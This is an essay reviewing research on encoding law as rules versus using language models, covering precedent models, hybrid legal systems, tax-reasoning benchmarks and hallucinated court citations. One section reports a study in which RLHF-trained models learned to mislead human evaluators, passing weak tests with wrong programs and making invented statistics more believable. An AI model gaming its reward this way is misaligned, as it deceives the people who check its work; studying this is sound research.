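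But the rankings often depend on interpretation. A court cannot tell whether the consumer act takes priority until it has decided that the buyer was a consumer. Legislators also save text by making parts of a general law apply to a special field "where applicable", without listing the parts. Linna and Linna note that where the law has a gap, a judge must still decide the case and cannot answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear"). A rule engine that draws no conclusion leaves the case undecided, so a court would still need a judge to finish it.

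### Duties and reasons that come from judgments

Some legal duties come only from court judgments. A column in Mint by a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal gives the example of the *Vishaka* case, in which India's Supreme Court laid down guidelines on sexual harassment at work in 1997. The guidelines bound every employer in the country, but they existed only in the judgment until Parliament passed an act in 2013. A compliance program that contained every Indian statute and regulation would have missed them for 16 years. Companies that sell compliance programs now employ people to read judgments and enter the new duties by hand.

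That works for *Vishaka*, where the court wrote its guidelines much as a legislature would. But most judgments decide one dispute and leave later courts to work out what else follows. Researchers have modelled this kind of reasoning since HYPO, a system that compared cases along "dimensions". A successor, CATO, replaced dimensions with factors, which *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) describes as typical patterns of facts that favour one side. In trade secret disputes, one factor is that people could have discovered the information by reverse engineering, and another is that the defendant did so.

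*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out two precise accounts of how such cases bind later courts, both due to John Horty. Suppose a company sues a former employee for using its recipe. Two factors favour the company: it took security measures (p₁), and the employee knew the recipe was secret (p₂). One favours the employee: anyone could have reverse-engineered the recipe (d₁). The company wins. Under Horty's result model, the precedent forces a win for the company in a new case if

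P(new) ⊇ {p₁, p₂} and D(new) ⊆ {d₁}

where P and D are the sets of factors for the company and for the employee. The new case must be at least as strong for the company as the old one. This is *a fortiori* reasoning, and a computer can do it by comparing two lists.

Horty's reason model also takes account of what the judge wrote. If the judge held that the security measures alone justified the result, the precedent establishes that p₁ outweighs d₁. The next company then wins even if its employee did not know that the recipe was secret. Under the result model, the court could decide that case either way. If the next employee reverse-engineered the recipe, both models allow the court to follow the precedent or distinguish it, because the judge in the precedent never weighed that factor.

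So precedent is partly computable. But people have to write the list of factors that the models start from and decide which factors each case contains. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) reports that HYPO, CATO and later systems needed extensive manual work of this kind. The factors are also vague. For example, a chemist with enough time and money can reverse-engineer almost any recipe, so a lawyer has to judge how easy reverse-engineering must be before that factor applies.

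Precedents can also clash. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two cases in which the second is stronger for the plaintiff than the first, yet only the first plaintiff won. A third case can then follow *a fortiori* from both, with opposite outcomes. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) resolves such clashes using the rank of each court and the date of each decision. Its model discards decisions made *per incuriam*, in which a court ignored a binding precedent from a higher court. In an earlier model that the paper discusses, the same mistake prevents the collection of cases from forcing any new decision. A programmer who chooses between these models is therefore also choosing how a court should treat another court's mistake.

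### Purpose

Fuller's main objection goes deeper than the truck. He imagines a statute that punishes sleeping in a railway station with a fine of five dollars. Police bring two men before the judge. One is a passenger who was waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train and dozed off sitting upright. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. The obvious encoding is:

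```
offence(P) :- in_station(P), asleep(P).
```

A literal reading of the rule convicts the passenger and acquits the man with the blanket. Fuller asks whether a judge who did the reverse would have been unfaithful to the law, and clearly thinks not. The word "sleep" is not vague here, since the passenger was snoring. In Fuller's view, even easy cases are easy only because everyone can see what the rule is for. People readily exclude a noisy car from a park that bans vehicles because the car would defeat any purpose the ban could plausibly have. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) summarises Fuller as claiming that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself.

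Hart had already given a reason to resist this. If courts could reopen every question in the light of social policy, he argued, rules would not control them at all, and "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". He thought that preoccupation with the penumbra had confused American lawyers as much as formalism had confused English ones. His disagreement with Fuller matters less to someone who wants to encode a statute, because both accept that there are easy cases, and the encoder doesn't need to know why they are easy. But Fuller's example of the passenger shows that the encoder can't find all the hard cases in advance by searching the text for vague words.

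A programmer can encode Fuller's preferred reading, roughly "to spread oneself out to spend the night, or as if to", but the rule then stores only the result of someone's reasoning about purpose. To represent the reasoning itself, researchers use argument frameworks, which allow contradictory arguments in the knowledge base. Janeček and Sartor give the example of Tom's bicycle. The park guard argues that "vehicle" includes bicycles because that fits ordinary language. Tom's side argues that it excludes children's bicycles because that fits the purpose of the rule, since small bikes help families to enjoy the park and endanger nobody. Each side applies a defeasible rule of interpretation, of which lawyers recognise about a dozen. The program accepts an argument if no accepted argument attacks it, and an argument can attack only those that are no stronger than itself. If the argument from purpose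 is stronger, the program rejects the guard's argument and, with it, the conclusion that Tom may not enter.

The framework computes which side wins once it has the arguments and their strengths. People can add arguments about strength, for example that a rule's purpose usually prevails over the ordinary meaning of its words, but at some point they have to stop arguing and enter a ranking. The advantage is that the losing side can see the ranking and challenge it.

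Heydari and Leowald answer a related objection they draw from Ronald Dworkin, who argued that judges find the law by working out which principles best justify existing legal practice. They reply that rules reached this way can still be formalised, and that the designers of the formal version can do the interpreting themselves. This is true of interpretations already made, but a judge of Dworkin's kind interprets afresh in each case, so the code would record the law as its designers understood it when they wrote it.

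### The category-error argument

In *The Epistemological Dilemma of Algorithmic Justice*, Huan Zheng (2026) argues that the whole project of computable law is a category error, because it treats law as a kind of thing that law cannot be. Drawing on Hart, Dworkin and the American legal realists, Zheng describes law as an open system that depends on purpose, moral commitment and social context. Zheng argues that rule engines are too rigid for such a system and that language models only imitate it. On this view, translating law into either form loses practical wisdom and the other capacities that make a judge's decision legitimate in a democracy.

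If the argument is sound, no program's output is a legal judgment, however often tests show that it matches what a good judge would have decided. But the argument applies to rule engines and language models alike, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It also does not rule out using either as a tool, and Zheng would have judges use AI as a foil for their own thinking.

Even if Zheng's argument holds, a program's output can still be correct. A clerk and a program that count the days to a filing deadline arrive at the same date, and the court will reject a late filing in either case. Zheng could answer that counting days is not legal reasoning. The thesis then covers only interpretation, where it adds to Hart's account of the penumbra the claim that whoever chooses must be a person who can justify the choice to the public and take the blame for it. That claim is serious, and it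 concerns political legitimacy more than logic. A program can meet this requirement by leaving the interpretation of each vague word to a named official, but not by leaving it to a language model.

Catanzaro, in *The Dead Law Theory*, reaches a similar conclusion about judges who ask ChatGPT what a statute means. Catanzaro argues that a language model manipulates symbols without access to their meaning, so its reliability does not matter. A pocket calculator has no access to meaning either, but its sums are correct because people have fixed what the digits stand for. People also supply the meaning for rule engines when they encode the law. The objection is stronger against a language model that has to interpret "vehicle", because nobody has fixed the meaning beforehand. Samuel (2023), in *Is Legal Knowledge Regressing (Thanks to AI)?*, makes the more modest complaint that some research on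 AI and law rests on discredited theories of legal knowledge, a problem that better theories could fix.

### A language model for the vague terms only

Some researchers use a language model for the vague terms and rules for everything else. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026), an expert draws the structure of an offence, in this case online hate speech, as a tree. For each leaf, the expert decides whether a program can compute it, as with a limitation period, or a language model must interpret it. The model receives only the context experts selected for that leaf.

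Two papers give reasons to doubt that a language model can fill this role. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the ordinary meaning of words and found that their answers changed with the phrasing of the question. Some models' answers correlated with people's judgments, but only under certain phrasings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a problem that better models would not remove. When the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping", he assumed that there was one correct answer. A rule engine builds in the same assumption if its input for a contested word can only be true or false.

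*Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, October 2026) is the most direct published test of this division of labour. It concerns Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, which lets an insolvency practitioner undo transactions that harmed a bankrupt company's creditors. In the paper's example, a director sells himself the company car a few months before the bankruptcy and, instead of paying, deducts the price from a loan he says he made to the company. He thereby recovers his own claim in full at the other creditors' expense. The practitioner can undo such a sale only if it was a voluntary legal act that harmed the creditors, and both sides knew or should have known about the harm. For certain transactions in the year before bankruptcy, the Act presumes this knowledge unless the other side rebuts it.

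Boven and colleagues wrote these rules by hand in Catala, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Even so, they had to make choices that the Act leaves open, such as treating one year before 29 February as 28 February. One language-model routine extracts the dates and simple facts from a description of the case. Three more determine whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it harmed the creditors, and who knew what, which requires eight yes-or-no answers. To guide these three, the system retrieves similar judgments from 846 Dutch decisions on the subject, along with any rulings by higher or lower courts in the same cases. Catala then computes whether the insolvency practitioner in the case can undo the transaction.

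The system was tested on ten cases from outside this collection, with three language models and with zero, five or ten retrieved judgments. The F1 scores below are for five retrieved judgments.

| Language model | Correct verdicts out of ten (0, 5 and 10 judgments) | F1, voluntary | F1, harm to creditors | F1, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7, 7, 7 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7, 7, 6 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
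| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 6, 6, 6 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Tossing a coin for each case would give seven or more correct verdicts about one time in six, so the verdicts alone are weak evidence. The scores for single terms are more informative. The models did fairly well on "voluntary" and on harm, but badly on knowledge. When GPT-5.5 answered yes to one of the knowledge questions, it was wrong about five times out of six. Some correct verdicts may therefore rest on incorrect inputs. Retrieved judgments made no clear difference to accuracy, but they gave the models real cases to cite, including one that the court had also cited.

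In one case, all three models found no proof that the debtor knew of the harm. The court had treated this knowledge as established because the other side had not sufficiently disputed it, which the models could hardly have inferred from the description they received. Mistral also placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. Catala compared the dates and correctly did not apply the presumption, but Mistral's written explanation still contained the mistake, so a reader would have seen a reason that played no part in the result. In another case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same precedent for opposite conclusions on harm. GPT-5.5 reached the same conclusion as the court, but Boven and colleagues consider both positions defensible.

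The rules worked as intended, and most of the difficulty came from the terms that Hart would have placed in the penumbra. The test was hard because the cases came mainly from a journal that selects them for their legal interest. One of the researchers, working alone, annotated the correct answers. The researchers did not have the same models decide the ten cases without Catala, so the results do not show whether the rules improved the verdicts.

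### Each architecture takes a side

A developer who chooses among these methods also chooses a theory of law, often without noticing. Shanklin, Novelli, Sartor and Floridi examined four families of legal AI for such assumptions, and they write in their abstract on Legal Theory Blog that nobody can fully infer them from a system's behaviour. For example, one program may keep Tom's bicycle out because a programmer wrote that all bicycles are vehicles, and another because a language model has learned that people often call them vehicles. The output is the same, but the first design assumes that an expert can settle interpretation in advance, and the second assumes that meaning depends on common usage. Referring the question to the guard is consistent with Hart's view, and an argument framework in which purpose can defeat ordinary language can accommodate Fuller's. Factor models come from the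 common law, where judges reason from case to case.

Lawyers have not settled these disputes, and courts in different fields of law tend to favour different positions. Shanklin and colleagues therefore warn against deploying a single architecture in every field. A ministry that used the same kind of system for every benefit, licence and penalty would impose one theory of law on officials and judges who hold several.

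### What rules can settle once the facts are fixed

Hart and Fuller would probably agree on which questions under the Heating Allowance Act a program can decide. Once someone has established the facts about Ana, a program can decide her claim under the version of the Act in force that month. If earlier rulings exist and lawyers have listed their factors, it can also determine whether any ruling forces a result. The Act's text does not settle whether a father who has his daughter at weekends "cares for a child", whether an unforeseen hardship justifies an exception, or whether a new fact is a good enough reason to depart from a ruling. A program can record the answers to these questions and apply them to everyone, but the authority for them has to come from outside the program.

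We can't work out from theory how often such questions arise. Reported judgments overstate their frequency, because people seldom go to court over cases that the rules clearly decide. Boven and colleagues note that under Article 42 the practitioner settles routine cases with an out-of-court declaration, which leaves no public record. An agency that handles thousands of similar claims can count how many need a decision about a vague word or an unlisted exception, and that count would be a better guide to the value of a rule engine than the dispute over vehicles in the park.

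## Whether language models are persuasive at the expense of accuracy

The case for rules usually starts from a complaint about language models, which Lecocq expressed by contrasting convincing texts with reliable conclusions. If training makes models more convincing by making them less accurate, a better model of the same kind will not help. If models instead make mistakes at a rate that developers can lower, the case for rules depends on how high that rate is and whether rules would catch the remaining mistakes.

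### Experiments on persuasion

The largest experiment on this question concerns politics, not law. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They told the model which side to argue on each of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group. A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

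The checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. Several changes that made the models more persuasive lowered that share, but others did not.

| What changed | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of a plain instruction to persuade | +2.3 on average across models | 62% for GPT-4o (March 2025), against 78% under a different instruction |
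| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 points |
| Training to copy successful conversations (Llama models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| Ten times more computing power in the first stage of training, with the same later training | +1.8 | Higher |

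The last row is evidence against a general rule that more persuasive models are less accurate, since the larger models did better on both. A fairly simple explanation for the first row is that GPT-4o ran out of good evidence and kept making claims. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. At the accuracy rates in the table, that means at least 15 accurate and nine inaccurate claims, compared with at most eight accurate and two inaccurate.

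Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the false claims themselves persuaded people. They told one large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This suggests that the inaccuracy was a by-product of saying more.

The experiment instructed all of these models to win an argument about a matter of opinion, not to find the right answer under a statute. The nearest legal task is drafting a brief, where the lawyer also wants to win and may ask the model for as much legal authority as possible. That request may well have the same effect, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

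An older study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), addresses the complaint about training more directly, because nobody asked its models to persuade. It applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to two small models with seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and was rewarded by a second model that predicted human judgments. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which stood in for a hurried human reviewer. The researchers then gave people three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

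After this training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, though the share that was correct hardly changed. They accepted 65% of the wrong answers about passages, up from 41%, and 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. Under one version of the reward, they misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than guessing between the two options. The model had often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, but after the training its arguments were more consistent and its invented statistics more believable.

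Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The damage therefore came from the reward, which is one reason for the interest in training on checkable results. But passing two simple tests is also checkable, and the programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. A reward based on a few worked examples of a statute could have the same weakness.

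The models were tiny by current standards, and the evaluators had only three minutes and judged no legal questions. A judge's clerk has longer than that to read a brief, but a tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice may spend less. Professional readers seem less easily persuaded by inaccurate answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, studies by the legal AI company Harvey found that hallucinations (false or unsupported statements presented as fact) were a primary factor in which outputs legal professionals preferred.

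### Invented cases in court filings

Critics of language models more often point to the courts. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations. In a few of these decisions, nobody confirmed that AI was used. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, put it at 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American entries, and lawyers for 587.

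Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a US federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge in October 2026. The judge's order cited an appellate decision that does not exist and quoted passages that are not in the legislation. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool.

These numbers cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The 2,184 bad filings would be about 11% of 20,000 such filings, but about 0.01% of 20 million. The count also leaves out every invented case that no court noticed or thought worth discussing. Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Models may have improved,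 lawyers may have started checking their filings, or judges may have stopped writing about invented cases.

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, published by Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes a test in which the centre's researchers gave several models the same hundred or so drafting tasks. They checked all the resulting citations, more than 8,000, against two case-law databases. GPT-4o hallucinated less often than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, did worse than GPT-4o, hallucinating 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain 1.3 hallucinated ones on average. People also make citation errors. The paper behind the test, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), describes an automated checker that found several in briefs filed with state supreme courts before language models existed.

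### Which errors a lookup can catch

Citations have a fixed format, so a model can easily produce one for a case that doesn't exist. Charlotin told AFP, in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that the only way to know whether a case exists is to check. Checking means searching a database, which involves no legal deduction. If someone entered an invented precedent as a fact, a rule engine would not detect the error. It would reason from the precedent correctly and list it in the trace. Comparing citations with a list of real cases, as Soh describes, is enough and doesn't require anyone to encode any law.

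Looking up citations does not catch every error. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53% and false quotations 20%, and a program can find both by searching for the case and comparing the quoted words with the judgment. Another 26% were real cases that the filing misrepresented. Such cases probably make up a larger share than this of the errors models produce, because a court is less likely to notice a misdescribed case than a missing one.

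*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited authority must be real and must also support the proposition for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the proceedings. Rules could check part of this, such as whether the deciding court's judgments bind the present court. But whether a judgment supports a particular sentence in a brief depends on what the judgment means, so someone or something has to read it.

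Models also seem to invent precedents far more often than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every mention of a law or precedent in the models' essays, and marked 66.9% of the precedents as hallucinated but only 14.8% of the laws. The models included OpenAI's o3, which is now old. Statutes are much easier to encode than precedents, so a rule engine would help least where the errors are most common. The study also tested a simpler remedy, which was to include the text of the law in the prompt, and the hallucination rate fell for every model.

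### Tests of legal research tools

Commercial research tools apply the same remedy on a larger scale through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and puts the documents it finds into the model's prompt. Some vendors promised that this would produce "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and colleagues (2025) registered their test plan in advance and found in *Hallucination-Free?* that three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, though less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. In the 2024 version of the paper, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately.

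These rates are out of date because both companies have since released newer products, Protégé and CoCounsel, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out. Charlotin's database lists each as the source of invented cases that came up in American court decisions in April 2026. So the newer products can still invent cases, but two entries are too few to show how often. Google and Anthropic have also begun selling legal products, and Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* (2026) found no comparable independent audit of either company's products.

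Newer tests are more favourable. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions about American law to three specialist products and ChatGPT in July 2025, and to lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. When the products answered, they were accurate 78% to 81% of the time, with ChatGPT at 80%. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lowered their scores, and they did better on four of the ten types of question. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and the test did not include the current LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products. Even so, the lawyers' score is useful because critics tend to compare language models with a lawyer who makes no mistakes.

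*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tests eight systems, which combine two search methods with four language models, on questions about the GDPR and a national civil code. It splits each answer into separate claims and reports the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, which ranged from 8% to 48%. On the civil code, replacing a small Llama model with GPT-5 cut the share from 46% to 8% with the same search method. On the GDPR, GPT-5's share was 20% with one search method and 36% with the other, so the search method matters as well as the model.

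The figures are rough. For some systems, the share of answers that contradict the evidence is higher than the share that either contradict it or lack support, which is impossible if both measures use the same evidence. The finding about false premises is easier to believe. In the set of questions written by hand, hallucination rates were high when a question contained a mistaken assumption that the system should have rejected. People without legal training are likely to ask such questions.

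### How often current models guess

Models now differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions in six fields, including law, and lets the model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026) and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

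A rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If c is the share of correct answers and h the hallucination rate, then

net score = c − h(1 − c)

Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, which works out to about 65% correct answers and 17% wrong ones. Carbon's score of 54 works out to about 59% correct and under 5% wrong. Opus answers somewhat more questions correctly, but Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers because it declines more often. A lawyer who checks every answer might prefer Opus, while a claimant who can't check any would be safer with Carbon. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. In an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

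All of these models learned to predict the next token, yet their rates range from 4% to 59%. Statistical training alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model guesses, and developers can change it. It is unclear from the figures which part of the later training made the difference, and a model's rate on legal questions may differ from its average. The figures also don't provide the guarantee that Heydari and Leowald want.

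A rule engine does not automatically do better when information is missing. If Ben's application left out a daughter, Artificial Analysis would count the Prolog program's refusal as a wrong answer. A programmer can prevent this by making the program ask about children before it decides.

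## Experiments in which the rules were encoded in advance

A hybrid system can reach a wrong answer because someone encoded the law badly or because the language model misread the case. Some researchers set the encoding problem aside by giving the rule engine rules that people have already written and checked, so the model only has to supply the facts. These conditions favour the translation design, so if it doesn't beat direct answering here, it has little chance when the model must also write the rules.

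### The SARA tax cases

In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme introduced SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment, which is now the most widely used dataset for tax reasoning. It contains nine sections of the US Internal Revenue Code and 376 short invented cases about taxpayers called Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dan. The question in 276 of the cases is whether a statement about the case follows from the law or contradicts it, and in the other 100 it is how much tax somebody owes. In one of these 100, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and her husband Bob earned nothing. They file separately, and Alice owes $6,621.

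SARA also contains hand-written Prolog translations of every statute, case and question. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) reports that Prolog answers every question correctly from these translations. If a hybrid system uses these rules and gets an original SARA case wrong, the mistake must therefore come from the language model's translation of the case.

The law in SARA is tidier than real law. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) explains that SARA's makers edited its nine sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests that includes SARA, notes that real questions about whether a statute applies seldom have a yes-or-no answer. SARA leaves out most of the borderline cases that Hart called the penumbra, so it tests the kind of law that best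 suits a rule engine.

### What Prolog added

Kordjamshidi and colleagues ran the largest comparison on SARA in May 2026, with twelve language models. For direct answering, the model received the statutes, the case and the question, and returned a brief explanation and an answer. For the hybrid, it received a vocabulary of Prolog predicates with instructions for using them, and wrote the facts of the case. Alice's income would look roughly like this:

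```
income_(pay17).
agent_(pay17, alice).
amount_(pay17, 39212).
start_(pay17, "2017-12-31").
```

The handwritten rules then computed the tax. A tax answer counted as correct only if it was right to the dollar. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Tax, direct | Tax, Prolog | Yes/no, direct | Yes/no, Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 82 | 83 | 82 |
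| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 85 | 89 | 84 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 83 | 94 | 86 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 88 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 88 | 95 | 87 |

Prolog made a very large difference to GPT-4o's tax calculations but almost none to GPT-5.1's. The percentages are consistent with a set of 96 cases, of which GPT-5.1 got 79 right on its own and 80 with Prolog. With Prolog, eleven of the twelve models scored between 79% and 88%, so it hardly mattered which of them translated the cases. An agency that had already encoded the tax rules could use an old, cheap model and get about the same results as with an expensive one.

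All twelve models answered the yes-or-no questions more accurately on their own than with Prolog. The gap was widest on the 172 questions that involve no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. GPT-5 got 90% of these right on its own and 81% with Prolog, while o4-mini got 92% and 76%. Since the rules were correct, the models must have made mistakes when translating the cases into Prolog. Such mistakes are easy to make under the instructions they received. In a `son_` fact the child is the "agent" and the parent the "patient", but in a `father_` fact the parent is the agent. If a model swaps the two, Prolog finds no dependent and answers no.

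### Memorised questions

SARA has been public since 2020, so the models may have been trained on its questions. To measure this contamination, Kordjamshidi and colleagues used a multiple-choice quiz to test whether the models could pick out the exact wording of a SARA case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote near-copies of each case by replacing single words, for example "for 2015" with "during 2015". The fifth option was always "none of these".

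Models often favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list, whatever the options say. The researchers therefore ran the quiz with near-copies only, found the positions that each model rarely chose, and then put the original in those positions. They calculated contamination as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often the model picks the original and pₑ is how often it picked the same position when a near-copy stood there. If a model chooses option B 10% of the time when it holds a near-copy and 82% of the time when it holds the original, κ is 0.8.

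The contamination scores ranged from about 25% for GPT-4o to over 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models tended to score higher. Gemini 3 Pro also had the best direct score on the yes-or-no questions. But GPT-5.1, which had the best direct score on tax calculations, had a contamination score of only 47% to 57%.

A model could recognise a question without remembering its answer. The quiz may also overstate recognition, because three of the four near-copies in the published sample contain the clumsy phrase "no additional taxpayer". A model that predicts legal English well could pick the original over these copies without having seen it before.

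### Altered rules and cases

A better test of memorisation is to change the questions so that a remembered answer is wrong. Kordjamshidi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to make a set of variations called SARA+. The model changed amounts and dates in the tax rules, making the same changes in the text and the Prolog version, and changed the figures in the cases by up to 30%. In the yes-or-no questions about altered cases, the false claims gave a tax figure about 1% to 5% too high or too low. The researchers checked the new rules and some of the new cases by hand, and ran the Prolog programs to get the correct answers.

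The next table compares the original questions with those in which both the rules and the cases had changed. The yes-or-no rows cover only the questions that involve numbers, and the averages include all twelve models in this part of the study.

| Model | Questions | Direct, original | Direct, altered | Prolog, original | Prolog, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes/no | 98 | 73 | 95 | 95 |
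| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes/no | 99 | 75 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | Yes/no | 80 | 80 | 92 | 80 |
| Average | Yes/no | 93 | 78 | 94 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | Tax | 80 | 74 | 83 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Tax | 81 | 73 | 88 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | Tax | 10 | 15 | 82 | 80 |
| Average | Tax | 58 | 50 | 83 | 80 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had substantially inflated the direct scores and that hybrid systems are more robust. Their most striking result, and the hardest to interpret, is that GPT-5's direct score on yes-or-no questions fell from 98% to 73%, while its score with Prolog did not fall. GPT-5 calculated 74% of the altered tax bills to the exact dollar, so it is strange that it did no better on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o calculated only 15% of the altered bills correctly but got 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, more than GPT-5.

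Contamination doesn't explain this pattern well. When only the cases changed, nine of the twelve models scored between 83% and 86% on the yes-or-no questions with numbers. Yet the contamination scores published for seven of those nine ranged from about 47% to over 90%. If each model were losing its own memorised answers, the losses should have varied more.

The scores may be similar because the correct answers came from the same Prolog rules that the hybrid used. If a rule's text and its Prolog version disagreed, for example over rounding, a model that followed the text would lose the mark and the hybrid would keep it. A fault that affected about one question in seven would produce roughly these scores. The published figures cannot show whether there was such a fault, but no error in the Prolog rules could have counted against the hybrid, because those rules defined the correct answers. In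 practice, a faulty rule can cause a claimant to be refused, and this experiment does not measure that risk.

The tax calculations are better evidence. A model can't get one right by guessing, and most of the stronger models did better on the altered questions with Prolog than without it. GPT-5 scored 15 points higher with Prolog, GPT-5.2 scored 23 points higher and Gemini 3 Pro eight. Small differences still call for caution, because scores with Prolog changed even when the models had the same case descriptions to translate. When the researchers changed only the rules, GPT-5 rose from 83% to 89% with Prolog, while o4-mini fell from 85% to 69%.

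Rewording the conceptual cases without changing any figures made little difference to either method. This is some evidence against the idea that the models had only memorised the text, though having memorised a case might still help a model answer a reworded version.

### Direct answering had no calculator

The comparison on SARA also combines two advantages of Prolog, which both applies the rules and does the arithmetic. When prompted to answer directly, the model had no calculator or way to run code, so it had to do the arithmetic token by token. Any program that can add and multiply might therefore have produced part of GPT-4o's 72-point gain. Testing a third group of models, with the statute in plain text and a tool for running code, would have separated the two effects.

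How long a model reasons before it answers matters at least as much. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on 91 of the SARA tax cases and accepted any answer within 10% of the correct figure. GPT-5 mini, which works through a problem before answering, got 96.7% right. GPT-5.2, a newer and larger model that skipped this step in its default setting, got 29.7%. When answers had to be within 1%, GPT-5 mini got 87.9% right and GPT-5.2 got 6.6% in a single run. A rule engine would therefore seem much more necessary when compared with GPT-5.2 in that setting than with GPT-5 mini.

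SARA's cases also contain all the facts needed, and the facts agree with one another. Sadowski and Chudziak tested models on cases with contradictory or missing facts. When they added statements such as "Alice and Bob file jointly" to cases that also said the couple file separately, the four most accurate models usually ignored the conflict. These models gave the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time and declined to answer at most 15% of the time. They did much better when information was missing, and almost never gave the original answer when Alice's income had been removed from the description.

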